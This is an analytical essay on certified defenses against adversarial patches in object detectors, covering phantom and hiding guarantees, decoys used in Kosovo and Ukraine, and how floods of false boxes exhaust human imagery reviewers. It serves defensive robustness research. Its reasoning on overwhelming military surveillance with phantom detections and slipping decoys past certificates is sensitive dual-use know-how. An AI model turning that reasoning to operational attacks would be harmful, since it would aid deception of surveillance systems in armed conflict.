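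They call the extension a strong empirical defense but give neither a proof nor test results for it. A certified classifier alone would not be enough for a proof, because its certificate applies to one fixed image, and here the attacker can influence which box the base detector returns and so which part of the image the classifier receives. A 416-by-416-pixel image contains about 7.5 billion possible boxes with whole-pixel coordinates. To guarantee against phantom objects, a defense would need a proof that, whatever the patch contains, the classifier rejects every box without a real object, except those the guarantee exempts.

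The classifier inside DetectorGuard can't provide this guarantee as it stands, because its scores have no upper limit. Suppose a modified classifier capped each score at 20 and scored every feature in the clean image 3 for "background" and 0 for "car". A box 200 pixels wide and high affects 841 features, of which a 32-pixel patch can corrupt 64. The other 777 add up to at least 2,331 for "background", while the corrupted ones add up to at most 1,280 for "car", so the classifier always rejects the box. A box 60 pixels wide and high affects up to 144 features. The 80 uncorrupted ones add up to only 240 for "background", so the attacker can get the box accepted as a car. Large phantoms are therefore easier to rule out than small ones near the patch.

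The extension could also break the hiding guarantee. As Xiang and Mittal describe it, DetectorGuard first uses the base detector's boxes to decide whether to raise an alert, then filters them. An attacker could let the base detector find a real car, and the resulting box would account for the objectness there and prevent an alert. If the patch then made the second classifier classify the car as background, the extension would delete the box. The operator would get neither a box nor an alert, even for a car that the original DetectorGuard had certified.

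Filtering the boxes before checking for an alert would fix this, because a deleted box could no longer account for any objectness. The hiding proof holds whatever boxes the base detector returns, so it would also hold for the filtered list. But filtering first would cause more false alerts, because the second classifier would sometimes delete the boxes around real objects.

### Better certified classifiers

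Certified image classifiers have improved since Xiang and Mittal suggested this extension. Some use a test much like the every-view rule. They cover different parts of the image in turn and raise a warning if any masked copy gets a different label from the full image. If every masked copy of a clean image gets the right label, no patch can change the label without causing a warning, because one of the masks covers the patch and that copy still gets the right label.

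Many images fail this test because covering part of an object can change its label. HiCert, a method from Zhou and colleagues, can certify some of these images by also using the classifier's confidence. It certifies a clean image if every wrongly labeled masked copy has confidence below a threshold τ. It raises a warning if any masked copy gets a different label from the full image, or gets the same label with confidence below τ.

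Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a crop of empty ground "car". In one masked copy of the crop, the mask covers the patch. If the classifier labels that copy "background", HiCert raises a warning because the two labels differ. The classifier might mislabel the masked copy even without a patch, but for a certified crop, its confidence in that wrong label must be below τ. HiCert then raises a warning either because the label differs from "car" or because it is "car" with too little confidence.

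With a patch covering 2% of the image, HiCert reduced the gap between clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet from 9.1% to 0.1%. A higher τ certifies more images but causes more warnings, and at τ = 1 HiCert raises a warning for every input. A small gap is therefore useful only if enough clean images still pass without a warning.

If HiCert classified the contents of each box, it could guarantee that the system would either remove a phantom or raise a warning in any box it had certified. Someone would still have to certify every box the attacker might choose. In practice, the guarantee would still not cover the patch's own location, since masking a patch that fills the whole box leaves nothing to classify.

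Another obstacle is that a camera in use may already have a patch in view. Earlier masking methods that recover the right label can't certify such an image, because their certificates require the label to stay the same under masking, and masking the patch changes it. *MRCert* looks for one mask after which three more masks, in any positions, leave the label unchanged. The first mask can remove the existing patch, and the other three test whether the recovered label would survive another patch.

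MRCert reached a certified accuracy of 35.1% on patched ImageNet images with a 16-pixel patch. Its proof assumes that every input is either a clean image or a patched version of one. An operator could use a similar certificate for detectors to identify the reliable boxes in the current image, which neither DetectorGuard nor ObjectSeeker makes possible.

### Guarantees that a class is absent

Some certified defenses already count false reports, but for classifiers that output labels without boxes. *Towards a Certifiably Robust Defense for Multi-label Classifiers Against Adversarial Patches* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2024) adapts PatchCleanser, a masking defense, to classifiers that list every class present in an image. The adapted version, Multi-Label PatchCleanser, labels each class separately as present or absent.

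The defense first covers the image with each mask in a set, at least one of which hides the patch completely. If the model gives the same answer for every masked copy, the defense returns that answer. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose answer differs from the majority and adds each possible second mask in turn. If a copy's answer never changes, the defense returns that answer. If no copy passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

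This defense can prove that a class stays absent. Suppose a clean image contains no bus, and the classifier predicts "absent" under every pair of masks. After an attack, the mask that covers the patch still gives "absent", with or without a second mask. If "absent" is the minority prediction, it therefore passes the second round. If "present" is the minority prediction, it fails, because one of the second masks covers the patch and gives "absent". The defense therefore returns "absent" whatever the patch contains, even a photograph of a bus. The same argument with "present" and "absent" swapped proves that a class stays present.

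This defense can miss small objects, but it does not exempt the patch's location. Suppose the only bus in a clean image is small enough for one mask to cover. That masked copy gives "absent" whatever second mask is added, so the defense misses a real bus. Jacob and colleagues used six masks along each side of a 448-pixel image and a patch 64 pixels wide. Equal masks must be at least 128 pixels wide to cover all 385 patch positions along a side. The defense can therefore miss objects that take up as much as about 8% of the image, four times the area of the patch.

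The results on MS COCO fit this explanation. On clean images, the defense lowered recall by more than 17 points and raised precision.

| Multi-Label PatchCleanser on MS COCO | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No defense, clean images | 88.07% | 79.23% |
| With the defense, clean images | 92.67% | 61.75% |
| Certified against one patch | 47.36% | 38.55% |

Jacob and colleagues suggest that masks may cause false negatives by hiding small objects. They also suggest that the undefended classifier's lower precision may come from confusing small unrelated objects with one another.

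The certified figures are lower bounds on precision and recall under any attack in the threat model. The precision bound is

certified precision = TP_lower / (TP_lower + FP_upper),

where TP_lower is the number of present classes that the defense certifies, and FP_upper is the number of absent classes that it fails to certify. It counts each uncertified absence as a false positive, because a patch might cause one. A defense that always listed all 80 classes in MS COCO would have a certified recall of 100%, but its certified precision on an image with two classes would be only 2/80, or 2.5%.

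The reported figures imply that, for every 1,000 correct labels in the test set, the defense guarantees about 386 and cannot rule out up to 428 false ones. Most of the 80 classes are absent from any one image, so the defense must have certified most absences. If images contained three classes on average, for example, it would leave at most about 1.3 possible false labels per image, out of 77 absent classes.

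The bound is also pessimistic because it adds up failures that may need patches in different places. In one of Jacob and colleagues' examples, a dog, a person and a bicycle each fail certification, but no single mask contributes to more than one failure, so one patch can hide at most one of the three objects. Accounting for this raises the number of guaranteed labels from zero to two, although nobody can say in advance which two. Across the dataset, this correction improved certified precision and recall by about 4%.

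*PatchDEMUX* generalizes the approach so that any certified single-label classifier can be used for the separate questions. It also counts every uncertified absence as a false positive. On MS COCO, its average precision (AP) was 85.3% on clean images and 44.9% under certification, compared with 91.1% for an undefended model on clean images. On PASCAL VOC, it was 92.6% on clean images and 56.0% under certification, compared with 96.1% for the undefended model. Certified AP accounts for false labels at every threshold, whereas ObjectSeeker's certified recall leaves them out.

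### From labels to locations

A certified list of labels can give a detector a limited guarantee against phantom objects. Suppose a system runs a detector and a defended multi-label classifier on the same image, then deletes every box whose label isn't on the classifier's list. If the classifier has a certificate that no bus is present, no patch can make the system report a bus anywhere, including on the patch. This follows from the certificate alone, so it holds for any detector.

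The filter does not protect against phantom objects whose class is already in the scene. The yard contains four cars and a truck, so both labels belong on the list, and an attacker could add twenty phantom cars without creating a false label. The guarantee would be more useful at a site where the class of interest is normally absent, because any report of it there would be a phantom.

The filter would also weaken a hiding guarantee. A car certified by ObjectSeeker would be guaranteed to reach the final output only if the classifier were also certified to keep "car" on its list. The guarantee would weaken most for small objects, because many objects in MS COCO would fit under one of the masks that Jacob and colleagues used, although a larger object of the same class could still keep the label on the list.

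Semantic segmentation would give more information about location because it labels every pixel, and "background" can be one of the labels. A certificate that a pixel stays "background" rules out a phantom at that pixel, even when there are real cars elsewhere in the image. The limit on phantom guarantees still applies, so either the certificate must exempt pixels under the patch or the model must miss real objects that fit there.

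Counting false positives by pixel also differs from counting them by box. A large phantom could turn thousands of background pixels into "car" and a small one only a few, so an operator couldn't tell from a high share of certified background pixels how many separate false objects a patch could create.

### Bounding false boxes under small changes

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry and colleagues, 2020), which predates DetectorGuard, gives a certificate that does bound the number of false boxes, but for a different attacker. This attacker makes small changes that can affect any pixel in the image. The square root of the sum of the squared changes must stay below ε, which was 0.36 in the main tests. If color values run from 0 to 1, turning a 32-by-32-pixel square from black to white makes this square root about 55, more than 150 times the limit.

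The method, called median smoothing, adds random noise to 2,000 copies of the image, removes most of the noise with another network and runs the detector on each copy. It sorts each copy's detected boxes by position and label into a fixed-length list, so that boxes for the same object tend to occupy the same slot, and it fills empty slots with infinite values. It then returns the median of each coordinate in each slot over all the copies.

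The median can change only so much under attack. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the attacked median must lie between these two percentiles of the results on the clean image:

lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ)

upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With ε at 0.36 and σ at 0.25, the percentiles are about 7.5% and 92.5%. If a slot is empty in well over 92.5% of the noisy copies, the median under attack must also be empty, so no permitted change can put a phantom there. Because 2,000 copies give only an estimate of the true percentiles, Chiang and colleagues widened the range so that each bound holds with 99.999% confidence.

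Certified precision is the number of certifiably correct boxes divided by the largest number of boxes the detector could return under attack. A box is certifiably correct if its label can't change and its IoU with the true box stays above 0.5 in the worst case. The denominator therefore includes possible phantoms as well as real detections that could move too far. The table shows how the results changed with ε on 500 MS COCO images.

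| Largest permitted change, ε | Certified recall | Certified precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 13.5% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| 0.36 | 9.1% | 28.9% |
| 0.50 | 6.8% | 15.8% |

On clean images, the same smoothed detector had a precision of 89.30% and a recall of 16.07%. As ε rose from 0.10 to 0.50, certified recall fell by half and certified precision by three quarters. Chiang and colleagues attribute the faster fall in precision to the growing number of boxes that an attacker might create. Calculated from these figures, the maximum number of boxes per 100 real objects rose from about 21 to 43, while the number of certifiably correct boxes fell from about 13 to 7.

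These bounds are probably loose, since the DAG attack lowered the smoothed detector's recall by only 1.1%, far less than the certificate allows. The method also takes about 2,000 times as much computation as running the detector once. In the main tests, smoothing reduced YOLOv3's AP on clean images from 48.66% to about 32%, and certified AP was only about 4%.

Changes this small can't paint a convincing car on empty ground, so a certificate against them doesn't have to exempt a location or give up small objects. Chiang and colleagues suggested extending their method to patches. A patch attacker can paint the car, so the extended method would have to either exempt a location or give up small objects.

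## Do decoys that look like real targets fall outside both guarantees?

Most decoys fall outside both guarantees, but a few mixed cases fall inside one of them. A decoy, such as a wooden tank or an inflatable rocket launcher, is a physical object built or painted to be mistaken for a real target. A detector that reports a wooden tank as a real one is wrong about what is there, but it may have interpreted the image as well as anyone could.

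### The decoy is already in the clean image

Every certificate starts from a clean image x and covers the set A(x) of images that a patch could produce from it. If a wooden truck is in the yard when the camera takes the picture, the truck is part of x. The certificate limits what a patch can change in that scene, but the detector can report the wooden truck without any patch.

A hiding guarantee is meant for real objects, but the proof doesn't depend on whether an object is real. The certification procedure uses the ground-truth boxes that annotators draw. An annotator working from photographs would draw a "truck" box around a convincing wooden decoy. The procedure might then certify that box, and certified recall would count the decoy's guaranteed detection as a success.

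A hiding guarantee can even force a detector to report a decoy. Suppose ObjectSeeker certifies a real truck in image x. Let x_d be an image with a decoy in the truck's place, identical to x except inside one region where the threat model allows a patch. Then x_d belongs to A(x), so the output for x_d must contain a box labeled "truck" on the decoy. The decoy could have a flaw that a person would notice at once, such as bare planks where the door should be, as long as the flaw fits inside that region. The detector can't use the flaw to reject the decoy, because it must report a truck whatever appears in that region.

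ObjectSeeker might also report decoys that its base detector would reject. Suppose the wooden truck has a convincing cab and a crude trailer, and the base detector gives the whole truck a low score. One of the masked views may show only the cab. If the score in that view is above the threshold for masked boxes, ObjectSeeker adds a "truck" box to the output. With DetectorGuard, a rejected decoy could cause an alert if the robust classifier classifies it as an object. These effects follow from how the two defenses work, but neither paper tests them.

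Protection against hiding can still help when decoys are present. Suppose an army has ten real trucks and ten decoys, and puts hiding patches only on the real ones. An undefended detector that finds two real trucks and all ten decoys has a precision of 2/12, or 17%. A defended detector that finds all ten real trucks still reports every decoy, but its precision rises to 10/20, or 50%.

### Treating the decoy as a patch

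We could instead treat the empty yard as the clean image and the decoy as the patch. A phantom guarantee would then seem relevant, but it must either exempt the decoy or make the detector reject a real truck that produces the same pixels.

A certificate also applies only if the decoy fits the threat model. A wooden truck that fills 200 by 100 pixels of a 620-by-620-pixel image covers 5.2% of it, about five times the area of the patch in ObjectSeeker's main tests, so a certificate for that smaller patch doesn't apply to the truck.

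The same decoy is too large when the camera is nearby, but it may be small enough when seen from high above. A square that covers 1% of an image is a tenth of the image's width, so a 7-meter truck fits inside it once the image shows more than 70 meters of ground across, ignoring the truck's shadow. A group of decoys would count as several patches, but the standard certificates allow only one.

### Provably stable and still wrong

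Work on image classifiers has shown that a model can have a valid proof of robustness and still give the wrong answer. An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's output while the correct label stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the reverse, where the correct label changes and the output does not. If f(x) is the model's label and O(x) is the true one, an invariance adversarial example x* satisfies

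f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε,

where x is an image that the model labels correctly and ε limits the size of the change. The true label of x* must also be a real class, so turning a digit into a meaningless scribble doesn't count.

They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each digit, a program searched for the most similar digit of a different class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to resemble it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labeled a mix of altered and unaltered digits.

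A proof guaranteed that one of the models would label at least 87% of the test images correctly even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 digits that the program had altered within that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the people's labels only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched the people's labels only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but many of the changes it covered had turned one digit into another.

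Robust training made this problem worse. When people relabeled a digit that the program had altered, an undefended model gave the new label 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five models trained or designed to be robust. These were small images of single digits, so we can't infer from them how often a patch-certified detector would make such mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which models had become robust to large changes.

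Labeling the decoy with bare planks for a door as a truck is a similar error. The detector must give the same answer for every pattern in the patch region, and one of those patterns shows that the truck is a fake. A convincing decoy is a different problem, because Tramèr and colleagues define the true label as the one people would give the image. People would label a good wooden truck "truck", so the detector is correct by this definition. Its answer is wrong because of a fact about the yard that isn't in the picture.

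Tramèr and colleagues also exclude unlimited changes, since an attacker could then replace the image with any other that the model already gets wrong. Putting a decoy in an empty yard is much like such a replacement, so their experiments apply more closely to crude decoys than to convincing ones.

Choosing the permitted changes more carefully wouldn't solve the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always places images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. For decoys, anyone defining a threat model that included every disguise of a real truck and excluded every picture of a fake one would already need a way to tell the two apart.

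### Patched decoys, painted outlines and disguised vehicles

Some deceptions combine a decoy with a patch, or disguise a real vehicle. The table shows which guarantee would apply in each case. The last column assumes a phantom guarantee that exempts any box with at least half its area on the patch.

| Case | Hiding guarantee | Phantom guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A small patch makes the detector report a decoy it would otherwise ignore | Does not apply | Could rule out the box |
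| A flat outline of an aircraft on the ground | Does not apply | Exempts the outline if it fits the permitted size, otherwise does not apply |
| A real truck with a disguise over its whole surface | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| A real truck with a disguise on one small panel | Could guarantee detection | Does not apply |
| A civilian car carrying soldiers | Could guarantee a "car" box | Does not apply |
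| A crude decoy without a patch | May force the detector to report it | Exempts the decoy if it fits the permitted size, otherwise does not apply |

A decoy with a patch on it is the clearest exception to the claim that decoys fall outside both guarantees. A 62-by-62-pixel patch can cover at most 19% of a decoy that fills 200 by 100 pixels, so a box around the whole decoy would not be exempt from a phantom guarantee. The guarantee could rule out that box if the detector ignores the decoy when it has no patch. If the detector reports the decoy even without a patch, the false detection is already in the clean output, and there is nothing for the guarantee to preserve.

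A patch may also make a decoy easier to expose. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, studied patches designed to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans from detectors run on overhead images. The patches were on average 24% more detectable than the vehicles. A system that looks for patches could therefore flag the decoy, but this would be an empirical defense without a proof.

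A painted outline is literally a patch. An outline 30 meters long would fit in the 1% square if the image covered more than 300 meters of ground. From directly overhead, the outline may look very much like the real aircraft, but from a low angle it is visibly flat. Any shadow painted beside it will match the sun for only part of the day.

Disguises for real vehicles are closer to hiding attacks, but a hiding guarantee applies only to changes within a permitted patch region, and these disguises usually cover more of the vehicle than that. For example, *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) alters the texture and shape of a whole vehicle, using only changes reproducible with few resources and little special equipment. It mentions military camouflage as one possible use.

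Soldiers could also make a real tank look fake by covering it with planks and plastic sheeting. Even if the detector correctly reports a tank, a person looking at the picture may dismiss the report. Someone who uses a real civilian car for a military purpose doesn't need to fool the detector either. Haun, who flew missions for NATO over Kosovo in 1999, saw Serbian troops drive civilian vehicles from village to village. NATO's rules put those vehicles off limits to airstrikes. The label "car" would have been correct, and a guarantee that preserved it would not have covered who was inside.

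An image of a crude decoy contains evidence of the deception, so a better detector could learn to reject the decoy. If the detector had a separate class for decoys, ObjectSeeker could certify that a box labeled "decoy" stays on the object, but an attacker could still add a "tank" box beside it. The detector would also have to recognize the decoy in the clean image, which depends on its accuracy and training data.

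There seem to be no published measurements of how often object detectors report decoys. The nearest recent work is *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), which compares six versions of YOLO and two variants of DETR on military vehicles seen from the air and the ground. It tests whether ready-made detectors can find such vehicles without large military training sets. A detector's accuracy on real tanks doesn't show how it would respond to wooden decoys.

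### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

The best-documented recent case of decoy use is NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that Yugoslav forces in Kosovo put out decoy tanks made of wood and plastic sheeting, along with fake mortar positions and bridges. The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo* also reported fake guns and painted roads. Haun recalled that the number of decoys grew as the war went on.

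How well the decoys worked is hard to establish, because the two sides disagreed about how much real equipment NATO had hit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) gives these competing figures:

| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armored personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Serbian military, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
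| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

Part of the gap comes from what each side counted. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000), investigators on the ground found 14 wrecked tanks and 12 wrecked self-propelled guns, and *Newsweek* reported only the tanks. NATO added 67 strikes it had confirmed from other evidence and argued that the Serbs had removed the damaged vehicles. The ground team arrived about four weeks after the last strikes, so the Serbs had time to remove them.

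Dejevsky (2000), in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*, reported that the investigators' internal document listed only 58 accurate strikes, while NATO had confirmed 744 at the end of the war. *True Blue*, the magazine's defense of NATO's figures, is not independent, because its writer had worked as a consultant to the Air Force on its analysis of the campaign. A critic replied in Air & Space Forces Magazine that NATO's team had made a case for only 77 tanks, then reached 93 by reclassifying 16 repeated hits as separate ones.

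NATO's own assessment counted 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes, or about 2%. Castle (1999), in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, gives a fuller breakdown of the 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. NATO counted 93 as successful, 19 as duplicates and nine as strikes on decoys, and could not confirm the other 60. Strikes on decoys therefore made up at least 5% of the reports, and as much as 38% if all 60 unconfirmed strikes hit decoys.

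These figures come from pilots and the sensors they used. They show that decoys can draw attacks even when people choose the targets, but they don't measure how often a modern object detector would report the same decoys.

Both sides have used decoys in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukrainian forces have put out wooden copies of rocket launchers and inflatable vehicles. Russian forces have painted outlines of aircraft on airfields and sent cheap decoy drones alongside armed ones. Unlike the other decoys, a decoy drone is a real drone, so a detector that labels it "drone" is correct, and a hiding guarantee could apply to it. The deception is about what the drone carries, which may not be visible.

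The law of war permits decoys such as fake tanks, so anyone who uses a detector in war has to expect them. Article 37(2) of Additional Protocol I (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions*) states that ruses of war are not prohibited and lists decoys among its examples. Article 37(1) prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which includes posing as a civilian to get close enough to attack.

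### What can tell a decoy from a target

A real tank usually differs from a wooden one in ways that a single photograph doesn't show. Its engine gives off heat, its metal reflects radar, and it leaves tracks when it moves. NATO's investigators used such evidence after the strikes in Kosovo, including tracks left when damaged tanks were dragged away. They counted a strike as successful only if at least one other source supported the pilot's report. For 45% of the confirmed strikes, they had two or more.

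Decoys can also fake each of these signs. In Kosovo, observers found pans of water inside some decoy tanks. The water warmed in the sun and helped the decoys imitate the heat of a real tank. A metal reflector can give a lightweight decoy a strong radar echo.

Repeated looks can help because a real vehicle will probably move at some point. Suppose half of the tanks in an area are decoys that never move, and each real tank has a 60% chance of moving on any given day. If a tank hasn't moved after one day, the probability that it is a decoy is

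0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.71.

After three days without movement, the probability is 0.94, provided that a real tank's chance of moving each day doesn't depend on whether it moved on earlier days. But a crew that knows someone is watching may leave a real tank parked, and soldiers can tow a decoy to a new position at night. Xiang and Mittal expect that using several video frames could make detection more robust, but they leave this to future work.

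Such evidence changes how likely it is that a target is real, but a certificate would need a limit on what the attacker can do to every sensor. If the attacker could alter the visible image but not the heat image, a system that reported a tank only when both images showed one would reject every cold decoy, as long as nothing else there looked like a tank in the heat image. The proof would depend on the assumption that nobody can fake the heat, which the pan of water used in Kosovo makes doubtful. If the attacker can match every reading, a system that reports the real tank must report the decoy too.

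## In surveillance, is a missed object worse than a phantom?

A missed object is usually worse in surveillance if people have time to check everything the detector reports. If an attacker creates enough phantoms to use up that time, reviewers may find fewer real objects than they would during a hiding attack.

The usual view is that a missed object is worse, because a surveillance system exists to notice things. A person checks each box before anyone acts on it, so a false box wastes a few minutes. A missed object can do much more harm, because nobody knows to look for it. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) recounts how photo interpreters found Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, which gave the American president thirteen days to act. He would have lost that time if they had missed the missiles, whereas a false sighting that a colleague caught would have wasted only the time it took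 to look again.

### Comparing the costs

We can compare the two kinds of error by multiplying the number of each by its cost:

total cost = M × c_M + F × c_F

M is the number of real objects that nobody finds, F is the number of false boxes that people check, and c_M and c_F are the costs of one missed object and one false box.

In an invented example, a detector runs on a day's images of an area with 20 real vehicles. It finds 18 of them and also returns 50 ordinary false boxes. Each check takes two minutes, so checking all 68 boxes takes about 2.3 hours. If a miss is as bad as losing two hours of work, it is 60 times as bad as checking a false box. With c_F at 1 and c_M at 60, the weighted total for the day's errors is 2 × 60 + 50 = 170.

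A hiding attack that cuts recall to 30% leaves six of the 20 vehicles detected and raises the total harm to 14 × 60 + 50 = 890. If people check every box, a phantom-object attack that adds 500 false boxes raises it to 2 × 60 + 550 = 670. The usual view is correct in this case, since hiding 12 vehicles does more harm than adding 500 phantoms.

But checking 568 boxes takes almost 19 hours. Suppose the reviewers have three hours, enough for 90 boxes, and check them in random order.

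| | Boxes | Precision | Time to check all | Real vehicles reached in three hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68 | 26% | 2.3 hours | 18 |
| Hiding attack | 56 | 11% | 1.9 hours | 6 |
| 500 phantoms | 568 | 3% | 18.9 hours | About 3 |

During the phantom attack, the detector still draws boxes around the other 15 vehicles, but nobody looks at them in time. Counting these vehicles as missed raises the attack's cost to about 1,116, compared with 890 for the hiding attack.

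If the output has N boxes, D of them on real objects, and reviewers have time for K checks, the expected number of real objects they reach is

D × min(1, K/N).

The reviewers in the example have time to check 22 more boxes than they normally get, so the first 22 phantoms only use up spare time. After that, each additional phantom means one more box goes unchecked. The next five reduce the expected number of vehicles the reviewers reach by about one, and a total of 202 phantoms reduces it to six, the same as under the hiding attack. The usual view holds when there are few phantoms or ample review time, and fails when there are far more boxes than the reviewers can check.

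### Ways to cope with a flood

Reviewers could group boxes by location instead of checking them in random order. If the 500 phantoms came from ten patches, each visible in 50 images, checking one box per patch and the 68 ordinary boxes would take 78 checks, which would fit into three hours. But the attacker could then park a real vehicle at a place the reviewers had learned to skip. Reviewers could also sort boxes by confidence, but that would help only if the phantoms scored lower than the real vehicles, and attackers design phantom patches to score high.

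A flood of phantoms is also easier to notice than a hiding attack. If the list jumps from 68 boxes to 568, the operator can see that something is wrong and call in more reviewers. A hiding attack makes the list 12 boxes shorter, which may look like a quiet day. This is a good reason to worry more about hiding wherever extra reviewers are available. The example assumes an attacker can create 500 phantoms, but it's uncertain whether a printed patch can reliably do that.

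### How well people find rare targets

The example assumes that reviewers recognize every real vehicle they reach. In visual search experiments, people miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in at most 10% of trials.

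Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that it also occurs in trained radiologists and American airport security officers.

For someone reviewing a detector's boxes, the prevalence of real vehicles is the detector's precision. The 500 phantoms lower it from 26% to 3%, and the hiding attack lowers it to 11%. If reviewers overlooked 30% of the real vehicles they reached in both cases, they would recognize about two during the phantom attack and four during the hiding attack. The share they overlook may be smaller, because checking a marked box takes less searching than scanning a whole image.

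Some of these misses may come from a sensible change in how much evidence people require. In signal detection theory, a reviewer who wants to minimize expected cost should accept a box as real when

P(evidence | real) / P(evidence | false) > ((1 − p) / p) × (c_A / c_R).

Here p is the share of boxes that are real, c_A is the cost of accepting a false box and c_R is the cost of rejecting a real one. The ratio (1 − p)/p is the number of false boxes per real one, which rises from 2.8 to 30.6 when the phantoms appear. If the costs stay the same, the reviewer should therefore require evidence 11 times as strong, and so will reject more real vehicles. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analyze earlier studies of such shifts in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, and note that targets make up well below 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. People therefore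 already do this kind of work with rarer targets than in the example.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. A long list of phantoms could therefore reduce the quality of each check as well as the number of checks per vehicle.

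Researchers have found few good ways to help people detect rare targets. *Individual differences* describes attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. The only method that increased detection was inserting short periods with many targets and telling people whether their answers were right, but it also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that unequal rewards for different targets helped people find rare ones, but prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward. Telling reviewers that misses are very serious may therefore help, but not enough to offset the effect of many phantoms.

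Two other effects could matter when a detector supplies the boxes. After many false alarms, reviewers could respond less to later alarms and dismiss real vehicles, an effect called alarm fatigue. They could also trust the detector too readily and accept phantoms, which is called automation bias. The low-prevalence results don't show how strong either effect would be in imagery review.

### Detectors in military imagery analysis

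Pierson was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial images for the American government. She describes how Project Maven, launched in 2017, used object detectors on drone video because there was more of it than analysts could watch. Analysts in the project began to supervise the detectors' output instead of scanning everything by hand. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven's computer vision as part of several military analytic workflows.

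Pierson reports that most imagery analysis had not changed this much by January 2026. Analysts still scanned images and identified objects by hand, and treated a detector's output as advice. They were personally responsible for their judgments and had little official guidance on using confidence scores. Her account suggests that analysts are more likely to trust detectors too little than too much, but it describes working habits and doesn't measure errors. She also wants agencies to use computer vision much more widely.

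Manual scanning gives some protection against hiding attacks. An analyst who examines the whole image may still see a truck that a patch hides from the detector, but one who looks only at the detector's boxes will miss it. Hiding attacks therefore do more harm as analysts rely more on detectors. So do floods of phantom objects, because analysts then spend more of their time checking boxes.

Two reports show why speed matters in this work. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reported that analysts had sorted through 40% more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision. *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025) describes a contract to deliver detections of aircraft, ships and vehicles within hours of image capture. A 19-hour backlog of boxes would cancel much of that speed advantage.

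A flood of phantom objects could also affect many users at once if they rely on the same detections. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports an official's statement that the Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analyzing data.

### What the guarantees add

Some weaknesses of the hiding guarantees are less serious when a person reviews the detections. An analyst can recognize a truck from a box around only half of it, or correct a wrong label. Pierson notes that knowing whether an object is a tank or a truck is often enough for analysis. An image-sized box is much less useful, because the analyst still has to search the whole image.

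ObjectSeeker guarantees that a certified object has a box, but not that anyone looks at the box. On MS COCO, it certified 41.5% of objects against a patch lying away from them. If the same share applied to the 20 vehicles in the example, about eight would be certain to have a box. Without a defense, the hiding attack leaves six with boxes. But if the patches hid all the vehicles other than those eight and also created 500 phantoms, reviewers with three hours would reach only about one of the eight.

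Xiang and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker, like DetectorGuard, certifies large objects more often than small ones, especially against patches on the object. Xiang and Mittal argue that missing a big nearby object is much more serious than missing a small distant one. That makes sense for a car, which has less time to avoid a nearby object. But in surveillance, an object that fills only a few pixels may be the one the analyst most needs to find.

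In an overhead image at 30 cm per pixel, a truck 7 m long and 2.5 m wide fills only about 23 by 8 pixels. The 32-pixel patch in DetectorGuard's tests would be 9.6 m wide on the ground and could cover the whole truck, so no defense could certify the truck against it. A 2 m patch on the roof would be about 7 pixels wide. By the formula for corrupted features, the truck would affect at most 35 of the features DetectorGuard uses, and this patch could corrupt 25 of them.

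DetectorGuard's alerts also take up review time. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, its false alert rate ranged from 0.1% on KITTI to 5.2% on PASCAL VOC, depending on the base detector. At those rates, 10,000 images a day would produce between 10 and 520 false alerts. If each image took ten minutes to search, an analyst would need between 1.7 and 87 hours to review them. An attacker who can provoke alerts would need only 18 to use up the three hours in the example, compared with 90 phantom boxes.

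An operator could change DetectorGuard to return the boxes along with the alert and show the analyst the cluster that caused it. The hiding guarantee would still hold, and an alert provoked by an attacker might take no longer to check than a phantom object.
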